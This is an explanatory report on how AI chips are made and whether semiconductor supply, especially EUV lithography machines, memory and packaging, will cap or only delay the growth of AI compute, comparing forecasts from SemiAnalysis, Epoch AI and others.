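# How far semiconductor supply chains limit the growth of AI and its replacement of human work

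## How AI chips are made and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic inside AI models. Only a few companies can make these chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. This could limit how much AI grows and how much paid human work it takes over, because every task AI performs occupies a chip for some length of time. Some analysts expect the supply of chips to cap both, others expect it only to delay them, and a third group worries mainly about the sudden loss of one supplier or region. They disagree about how chip production will change, but how it works today is fairly well known.

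### Compute, tokens and H100-equivalents

An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small circuits that work in parallel to multiply and add very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy (2026), estimates that they are several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors. The industry calls this computing power "compute" and counts it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single multiplication or addition.

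AI companies use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks of calculation, and the compute used for it mostly affects how capable AI becomes. Inference is running the finished model for users, so inference compute mostly affects how much work AI can do in a day. Inference has been growing in importance. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and companies often sell access to their models by the million tokens. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, told investors that the move from answering queries to carrying out commands was bringing another increase in token use.

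To add up chips of different makes and speeds, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip that performs 2,500 trillion counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a data centre with 40,000 of those chips has 100,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). The total, including both Nvidia and Chinese chips, would be around 2 million. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, and chips with the same score can differ considerably in memory, which matters greatly for inference.

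### From design to data centre

Most of the company names in the table come from Epoch AI and Carpinelli and colleagues.

| Step or input | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (with Broadcom), Amazon (with Marvell and Alchip), Huawei |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA |
| Blank silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
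| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec (Taiwan), Dell, HPE and Supermicro (US) |

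An Nvidia Blackwell, from the family that followed the H100's, is an assembly of several parts that the industry calls a chip. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*, it holds eight stacks of memory and two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A die is a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer.

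**Design.** Nvidia's engineers decide what the circuit should do, describe its logic in code, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that code into a physical layout of billions of transistors. They then simulate the result and fix errors. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts this work at a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. Google's first four TPU generations went into use 15 to 27 months apart. The layout has to suit one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The factory supplies a "process design kit" with the node's rules, and a designer who switches to another company's factory has to redo much of the physical design.

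Nvidia has no factory to make its chips, so it sends the design files to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Before production starts, a mask maker writes the pattern of each layer of the chip onto a photomask, which works rather like a stencil.

**Wafer and printing.** Suppliers grow silicon in furnaces, slice it into wafers 300 millimetres across and polish them. In a chip factory, or fab, machines then build up the circuit on each wafer layer by layer. They deposit a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the pattern from a mask onto the coating, a developer washes part of the coating away, and etching removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. Other machines polish the surface flat, clean it, and fire in atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The cycle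 repeats hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them.

The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors and uses a mask that reflects it. One recent model can process up to 220 wafers an hour, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. A wafer still takes months to finish because it goes through many passes and waits between them. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US chip industry's trade association, gives an average of about 12 weeks for a finished wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

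**Testing.** Machines test the dies and saw the wafer apart, which takes one to four weeks according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. Many dies fail, and the share that work, called the yield, falls as dies get bigger. In a simple textbook model, defects occur at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, a die of 1 square centimetre, about the size of a phone chip, has a 90% chance of being free of defects. A die of 8 square centimetres, close to the size of those in a Blackwell, has a 45% chance. Designers can still sell some faulty dies by switching off the defective parts. Epoch AI uses yields of 50 to 85% for advanced nodes.

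**Memory.** A fast processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) addresses this by stacking memory dies, connecting them through vertical channels in the silicon and placing the stack beside the processor. The memory makers run their own fabs, so they work in parallel with TSMC. The 12-week average from Varas and colleagues covers semiconductors in general, including memory, and stacking and testing add to that time. The amount of HBM per chip has risen from 80 gigabytes on an H100 to 288 on the B300, a late version of Blackwell.

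**Packaging.** TSMC joins the parts using CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It first makes an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries fine wiring. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, likens the steps to ordinary wafer fabrication. The processor and memory go side by side on the interposer, and the whole goes onto a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The memory must be on hand before this begins. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage wastes the good processor dies and the memory. The last tests include a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even wafers from its Arizona fabs go to Taiwan to become finished chips.

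**Server.** Server makers mount the packaged chips on boards and add networking, power supplies, cooling and thousands of cheaper parts. Some, such as Dell, sell servers under their own brand, while others, such as Quanta, build them to order for data-centre owners. The work takes weeks rather than months and is easier to move than chipmaking. Nvidia, for example, has arranged for Foxconn to build its AI computers in Houston and for Wistron to build them in Dallas.

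These times add up to 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to working chip, not counting design and server assembly. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, similarly says that complex chips in general can take more than six months. So a chip ordered in January arrives in the summer, even if the design is ready and a fab has room.

### Why the process is hard to copy

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at the leading edge, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Yet textbooks cover much of what happens in a fab, and ASML's machines are for sale to customers whom export rules allow.

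Chips are hard to make partly because the process is so long. Varas and colleagues counted 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product, and the newest processes are at or above the top of that range. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one wafer in 1,000, only about 37% of wafers would survive them all. If each step ruined one in 10,000, about 90% would survive. A newcomer therefore needs near-perfect results at every step, and cannot get them by perfecting each step separately, because the steps interact. A film that is slightly too thick changes how the later etching works, and the damage may show up only in a test weeks later. Nvidia, whose software TSMC uses to analyse its production data, describes hundreds of thousands of process parameters across thousands of steps.

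No one can calculate the right settings for all of these in advance. Engineers find them by running wafers, measuring what went wrong, changing something and running more. A full round takes three to five months, so a fab can complete only a few in succession each year, although it can run many batches at once and test parts of the process separately. A company with large orders also has far more wafers to learn from.

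Chip fabrication uses as many as 300 different inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment, according to Varas and colleagues. A fab tests a new chemical on its own wafers before using it on customers' chips, because an impurity too small for the supplier to notice can still lower the yield. This process, called qualification, can take years for a critical material, and a fab that has finished it has little reason to change suppliers. Some of the machines took far longer to develop. EUV lithography took almost four decades to go from early demonstrations to commercial use. Customers also commit early, and TSMC has said, in remarks published by the trade site SemiWiki, that they now work with it at least two to three years ahead.

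Finally, much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in the skills and habits of the people who run the production lines. Carpinelli and colleagues count this hard-to-replicate know-how, along with the price of a fab, among the barriers that keep the industry concentrated in a few companies. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, describes how skills spread in established chip regions as people move between fabs, equipment makers and materials suppliers. TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan because, Wei said, the early production lines have to work closely with research and development. It began volume production with its 3-nanometre process there in late 2022 and plans to do the same in Arizona in the second half of 2027, even though it had all the blueprints from the start. Construction schedules and commercial choices account for some of that gap,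 so only part of it may reflect the difficulty of transferring know-how.

### What a leading fab costs and how long it takes

A leading-edge fab usually costs between $20 billion and $30 billion, most of it for equipment. In 2021, Varas and colleagues put the cost of a fab for advanced processors or memory at $20 billion. The consultancy IBS estimated about $28 billion for a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month at the newer 2-nanometre node, as reported in TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. A Taiwanese official estimated about $32 billion for a future 1-nanometre fab, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Racing to 1nm, Investing $32 Billion for Fab*. The last two figures are forecasts made before any such fab was running, and the rise in cost they predict is probably more reliable than the exact amounts.

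Published estimates of how long a fab takes to build differ because they start and stop at different points. Wei said on TSMC's call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, meaning to raise output and yield to the planned level, so full production comes three to five years after the decision to build. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, allow more than five years for some projects. The McKinsey Global Institute gives much shorter times, 12 to 16 months in Taiwan and mainland China and typically more than 24 in the United States and Europe, but it counts only from the start of construction to the first production, which leaves out design and permits. Its base case is also a fab for 28-nanometre chips, a technology several generations old. In TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S.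 Reportedly Costs Double* (2025), an executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, also describes a regional gap, saying that an American fab takes twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one.

Wei's timeline is the relevant one for the supply of AI chips, because a fab that has just produced its first wafers adds little until its yield rises. A company that wants more chips in 2030 has to start on most of the new capacity by 2027. Upgrading existing lines is faster. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which increases 3-nanometre capacity but reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

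### Why the scarcest input sets the output

Epoch AI treats processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as necessary for a finished AI chip. None can substitute for another, so manufacturers can make only as many chips as the scarcest of the three allows.

Suppose that in some week the industry has wafers for 10 chips, memory for 6 and packaging for 8. Then

output = min(10, 6, 8) = 6 chips.

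Suppose chipmakers have enough wafers for 10 AI chips, packaging for 8 and memory for 6. They can make only 6 chips, so memory is the bottleneck. A new fab that doubled the supply of wafers would not add any chips. More memory would immediately raise output, up to 8 chips, where packaging becomes the limit. The value of expanding one step therefore depends on the capacity of the others, and the bottleneck can move from one year to the next even if nothing goes wrong.

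Epoch AI counts unfinished Blackwell chips that, at the end of September 2025, had used logic wafers but not yet any memory or packaging. Chips normally pass through this stage, so their presence does not prove a shortage. If memory ran short, however, more chips would be stuck at this stage, unable to train or run a model.

The rule is strict only for a given chip design at a given moment. Stockpiles can cover a shortage for a while, and designers can change the design. If the 6 chips in the example each carry 288 gigabytes of memory, like a B300, the same memory would equip 9 chips with 192 gigabytes each, like the older B200. The three limits would then be 10, 9 and 8, and output would rise from 6 chips to 8, each with a third less memory. Whether that is a gain depends on what the chips are for. Designers can also switch to another form of packaging, such as Intel's, but only after redesign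 and new tests.

Lead times, the delays between deciding to add capacity and getting output from it, make the rule matter more for growth. Suppose every supplier in the original design decides today to expand to 12 chips a week, and that expanding takes one year for packaging, two for memory and four for wafers, which need a new fab. After the first year output is still 6, because memory has not expanded. After the second year it rises to 10 and stays there until the new fab is running.

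## The case that chip supply will cap AI growth

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made, so when chipmakers relieve one shortage, another input becomes the limit. Some analysts expect each new shortage to take longer to relieve than the last, until the industry is waiting for the few companies that make its most complex machines and lenses. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made this case in detail in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

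Patel says the first shortage was in CoWoS packaging and the next in electricity and data centres. Both eased fairly quickly. Packaging is much simpler than making chips, and Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, far less time than a fab takes. Chipmakers also increased supply for AI by shifting capacity away from phones and PCs, which used to take most of the industry's output. Patel thinks there is little capacity left to shift, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Making more AI chips will therefore require more fabs and more machines to fill them, and he expects ASML's EUV lithography machines to be the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029.

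### Why EUV machines are slow to build

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own long chain of suppliers. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, makes the light source, which hits falling droplets of tin with a laser until they give off EUV light. One stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity and have to line up to within a nanometre. The German company Zeiss makes most of the optics, including the curved mirrors.

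Extra money does not quickly produce extra machines, partly because the mirrors are so hard to make. Each machine needs about 18 of them, coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or the curve makes a mirror useless. Zeiss makes only about a thousand mirrors a year, enough for 60 machines, in a process closer to craft work than to mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and replacements would need years of training. ASML then needs many months to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer, rebuild it and test it again.

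A competitor to ASML could not simply buy the same parts. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts 5,100 suppliers to ASML and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, are working on other light sources, but the AI Futures Project considers such efforts early-stage.

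### From machines to gigawatts

Patel measures AI chips by the power, in gigawatts (GW), that a data centre full of them needs. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips, the Nvidia family that follows Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of memory.

Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. That makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, and memory must account for most of the difference because there are so few 5-nanometre wafers. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, then:

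75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes per machine

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips a year. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines and, with ASML's deliveries, will have about 700 by the end of 2030. That would be enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if every machine worked only on AI, and 100 GW if half of them did.

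This is far more than the industry makes today. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 GW a year by 2030, about a quarter of the total. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will need similar amounts, and Elon Musk has spoken of putting 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Together these ambitions exceed 200 GW a year, not counting the chips needed for phones.

Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data centre that depends on them costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore afford to pay much more for the machines, but Patel thinks supply is limited because ASML's suppliers need time to expand and doubt that demand will grow so much.

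### How the inputs compare with ASML's figures

ASML's figures broadly support Patel's count of machines, though the company now plans to expand faster than he expected. The past sales in the table come from *Financial performance* in ASML's 2025 annual report, and the plans come from the quarterly results that ASML (2026) published in July. Both sets of figures cover "low-NA" machines, the standard type, and exclude "high-NA" machines, which print finer patterns. ASML sold two high-NA machines in 2024 and four in 2025.

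| Year | Patel's estimate | ASML, low-NA machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 42 sold |
| 2025 | | 44 sold |
| 2026 | about 70 | capacity of about 65 |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 planned |
| 2028 | between 80 and 100 | about 110 under study |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | no figure |

In October, ASML's managers said that even these increases would not meet demand and that they were considering a larger one for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If output reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 210 to 220 GW a year. But machines delivered during 2030 will produce little that year, and without them the figure is 180 to 190 GW. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so Patel's 200 GW is still a reasonable approximation.

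His figure of 75 wafers an hour is harder to confirm, because ASML's recent NXE:3800 model can reach 220. Even the previous model had a rate of 160, ASML's managers said in a call published as Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. At the newer rate, 700 machines could make about 600 GW of chips a year. Real fabs run slower, probably because many of their machines are older and some layers need a stronger dose of light than the official rate assumes. But the gap is threefold, which is large enough that his figure should be checked against actual output.

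A rough check is possible for 2025. The energy-data company Enverus estimates that AI took 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes that year. At Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that share of 250 machines would make 14 to 18 GW of AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates that the world's AI data centres had reached about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and were growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which implies that they grew by about 16 GW in 2025. That falls within the range, whereas machines running at 150 wafers an hour would have made twice as many chips. The chips of 2025 used older processes than Rubin, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that 75 wafers an hour is about right for the machines in use then.

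The 200 GW ceiling is probably too low for 2030. ASML plans to introduce a machine in early 2027 that handles up to 260 wafers an hour, and it sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. Patel said in the interview that he left out such gains for simplicity. If the average machine became a third faster, the ceiling would rise to about 270 GW.

The share of machines that work on AI matters even more. Enverus expects it to reach only about 30% by 2030, which would give 60 GW a year by Patel's method. Enverus itself forecasts just 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. That looks too low, because AI data centres growing at 2.2 times a year from 30 GW would add about 36 GW in 2026. But if Enverus is right about the share in 2025, chipmakers can still move much more EUV capacity from phones and PCs to AI, which Patel disputes. Output could then grow quickly for several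 more years before the number of machines limited it.

### Whether older machines could fill the gap

Dwarkesh Patel objected that chipmakers could go back to 7-nanometre chips, which they can print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and more plentiful type. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also use in 7-nanometre chips.

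Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference. A large model runs on many chips at once, 160 in one deployment by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Splitting a model across more, weaker chips sends more data over the slow connections. He estimates that Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, when each user receives 100 tokens a second.

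This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because Blackwell and Hopper use the same generation of manufacturing technology. The gain came from design and networking, and Patel accepts that engineers could apply some of it to 7-nanometre chips. He also thinks companies might turn to older fabs if they needed compute badly enough. Older fabs could therefore raise the EUV ceiling, though the extra chips would cost more to run and use more electricity.

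### What a yearly limit does to total compute

The EUV calculation estimates the maximum number of chips the industry can make in a year, but AI companies also keep using chips from earlier years. If output stayed at 100 GW a year, total capacity could still grow by 25% in one year, from 400 GW to 500, and by 20% the next, to 600. A fixed limit on output at first only lowers the growth rate each year. It becomes a limit on the total once chips wear out or are no longer worth the electricity they use. If that happened after five years, the total would level off at 500 GW, because each year's new chips would only replace old ones.

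Even then compute would keep growing, because the new chips would do more work per gigawatt than the ones they replaced. The limit on output would also rise as ASML delivered more machines. Adding 100 machines to 700 raises it by about 14% a year, before any gain in speed. So the EUV argument implies a limit for any given year, but that limit rises over time, and compute could keep growing, though far more slowly than it does now.

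### Two linked forecasts

Europe 2031 forecasts this kind of slowdown. It estimates that AI compute, measured in gigawatts, used to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and now grows by a factor of about 2.2. It expects that factor to fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. Total AI compute would then be about 370 GW, more than ten times the 30 GW at the start of 2026.

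The paper compares this with a limit based on Patel's figures. It estimates that the world's EUV machines could make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if half of their capacity went to AI. The forecast needs about 340 GW of new chips, or roughly 40 to 44% of all EUV capacity. If AI got only the 30% of capacity that Enverus expects, the total in 2031 would be about 265 to 290 GW. The forecast therefore depends on AI taking a considerably larger share of EUV capacity than it has now.

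The total relies heavily on work by the AI Futures Project. The group's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, published in April 2025, projected growth of 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. According to Europe 2031, the same work implied 435 GW by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's own *Compute Forecast* gives the group's newer figure for 2030 as 300 GW, almost a third less. The draft extends that forecast by a year, to 373 GW, using a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens towards a maximum.

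Going from 300 to 373 GW is growth of 1.24 times, so the 1.25 for 2031 comes largely from the choice of a logistic curve, which always levels off, whatever happens to ASML's production. The AI Futures Project's cut from 435 to 300 GW is better evidence, because it shows that forecasters who expect very rapid AI progress have become less optimistic about hardware. But Europe 2031 starts from their numbers, so the two forecasts should count as one. They support slower growth over the next five years but provide little evidence about a lasting ceiling.

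### A limit from skilled labour

Skilled people are scarce across the chip industry, as they are at Zeiss. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, conclude that this shortage makes it unlikely that chip factories will provide more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative compute capacity by 2034. They say this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely.

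A limit of 10^36 FLOP is extremely high. The cumulative figure should mean all the operations that the chips could perform up to 2034. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them at 10^15 operations a second for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, gives:

15 million × 10^15 × 31.5 million ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP

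The limit, 10^36 FLOP, is about two million times as large. Even if the stock of chips kept growing at its fast past rate of 3.4 times a year until 2034, all the operations the chips could perform in those years would total around 10^34 FLOP, or about 1% of the limit. On this reading, the finding is a true ceiling, but AI is very unlikely to reach it by 2034. It rules out only scenarios in which AI hardware grows much faster than it ever has. Negele and colleagues themselves consider a significant expansion of chipmaking plausible. A shortage of engineers could still slow particular suppliers well before 2034, as Patel expects at Zeiss, but the limit doesn't measure that effect.

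### Longer waits at larger scale

Epoch AI made a different argument in 2025, which does not depend on any one machine or company. Investors do not know how much a given amount of compute will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to expand in steps and see how each one pays off before funding the next. The larger the step, the longer they have to wait, because an AI company that outgrows the chips it can rent or buy has to build new facilities. Epoch AI's estimates run as follows:

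| Investment in compute by one AI company | What it mainly requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a fab | about 2 years |
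| About $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Each step starts only after the one before it, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by about 2.2 each year. At that rate, OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

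This argument implies slower growth rather than a ceiling, since every step eventually gets built. Epoch AI also allows for a weaker effect, with each tenfold increase adding as little as four months. Builders can sometimes move much faster than usual, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. An AI company can also keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of its existing compute.

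So far, the expected slowdown is hard to see. Patel estimated that OpenAI had about 2 GW at the end of 2025 and would have 10 GW at the end of 2027, still growing about 2.2 times a year. At his price of $50 billion a gigawatt, 10 GW would be worth about $500 billion, while Epoch AI's extrapolation gives little more than $100 billion for the same date, even without delays. One reason may be that companies commit before they see returns. Nvidia has about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts, by Patel's count, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is already taking orders for 2028. Early orders let one expansion begin before the last has finished, even though they do not make a fab quicker to build. Epoch AI's argument depends on expansions coming one after another.

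The International Energy Agency also expects a delay more than a lasting limit. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth in data centres' electricity use less likely, but that investment in relieving them, including in chip manufacturing, could make growth after 2030 higher than the agency now projects.

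## The case that chip supply only slows AI growth

Patel's argument depends on how quickly ASML, Zeiss and the chipmakers can expand. Analysts who expect only a delay accept that expansion takes years, but a shortage also raises prices and profits, which gives every supplier a reason to build more. In the meantime, the companies that train the largest models can grow faster than chip production by taking chips from other users.

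### How a shortage attracts new capacity

Prices have clearly risen. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the year's increase in hourly GPU rental prices at about 30%. Even Hopper chips, almost two generations old, were getting more expensive, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026).

Chipmakers have responded by spending more. TSMC spent $101 billion on fabs and equipment in the three years to 2025, and in January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 (TSMC, 2026). In July it raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion and added $100 billion to its long-term plans for Arizona, bringing their total to $265 billion. Zhang, writing for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and that analysts expect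 it to spend about $75 billion in 2027.

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, also said in July that he saw no bottlenecks in these plans, because TSMC arranges capacity with its toolmakers well in advance. That is some evidence against Patel's view that EUV machines will run short. But Huang was speaking only about TSMC, and ASML's largest customers could get all the machines they want while the rest of the industry does not.

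Supply has responded slowly, partly because TSMC doesn't charge as much as customers would pay in a shortage. It calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" and decides what to build by studying its customers' plans. Before raising the budget in January, Wei spent three or four months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was making them money, since overbuilding would be a disaster for TSMC. The boom in AI chips began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. The company now lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house its machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two more years. A 3-nanometre fab that TSMC announced in October should start volume production in the first half of 2028, more than five years after the boom began.

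High prices can also keep capacity away from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM, or more, so memory makers have less reason to switch production to HBM, at least in 2026. AI companies may therefore have to pay more to get it.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. GPT-4's training compute exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, by a similar factor.

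The researchers considered four things that might prevent this. They projected the supply of each to 2030, mostly from companies' plans and industry forecasts, and calculated the largest training run that supply would allow.

| Possible constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
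| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency here means the delay in each step of training that remains however many chips share the work. The range for power assumes that a company can spread one training run over data centres in several regions.

Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with plans for packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It assumed that one company would own 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips, use about 80% of them for training, and run them for two to nine months. Its central estimate was that a single training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, while a run on the trend line needed only about 20 million.

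Power left a much smaller margin than chips. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW, and Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-supplied company could obtain about 8 GW. It therefore ranked power as the first constraint and chips as the second, and judged the run likely to be feasible by 2030. It left largely open whether any company would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

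### Chips became scarcer than power

By 2026 chips had overtaken power as the tighter constraint. In January Wei said that when he asked cloud companies about electricity, they told him they had started planning for it five or six years earlier. They said that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. Two months later Chiam and colleagues declared a "silicon shortage phase", in which companies would build even more data centres if they could get the chips. Epoch AI's researchers had also moved away from the 2024 ranking. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, four of them argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people think.

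The 2024 forecast also misjudged which part of the chip would run short. It expected packaging and memory to limit production, because the H100s made in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. This was still broadly right in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM that year, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their main AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of that family's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and PCs.

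These sources are not neutral. The cloud companies wanted TSMC to expand, so they had a reason to stress its role in the shortage, and Chiam and colleagues work with Patel at SemiAnalysis. Some analysts, including the Washington think tank CSIS in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, still consider power the main constraint. But TSMC's spending suggests that it believes its customers. According to Zheng (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders.

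### What the shortage means for 2030

Epoch AI's ranking was wrong for 2026, but its forecast was about the largest single training run in 2030. There is a shortage, in that customers want more chips than they can get at current prices, but production has still grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from about sixfold growth in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since then, though they are not statistically significant.

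A rough calculation shows how much growth the forecast needs. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that total had tripled in a year, so they sold about 13 million in 2025. Growth of 2.5 times would bring sales to about 33 million in 2026. Suppose sales then stopped growing altogether. By the end of 2029 the world would have

20 + 4 × 33 ≈ 150 million H100-equivalents,

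if none had worn out. A company that used 80% of its chips for training would need 25 million of them to run the 2 × 10^29 FLOP job, or about 17% of the total. That is well within the 10 to 40% that Epoch AI assumed. So the run looks feasible on chip supply even if production stays flat after 2026.

Epoch AI's central estimate for chips, 9 × 10^29 FLOP, is much more vulnerable to a slowdown in chip sales. A company with 20% of the world's chips would have 100 million for training at the end of 2029 only if sales kept growing about 2.2-fold a year. Patel and Europe 2031 doubt that growth can stay so fast. Their argument casts more doubt on whether training compute can exceed the trend than on whether it can keep up with it.

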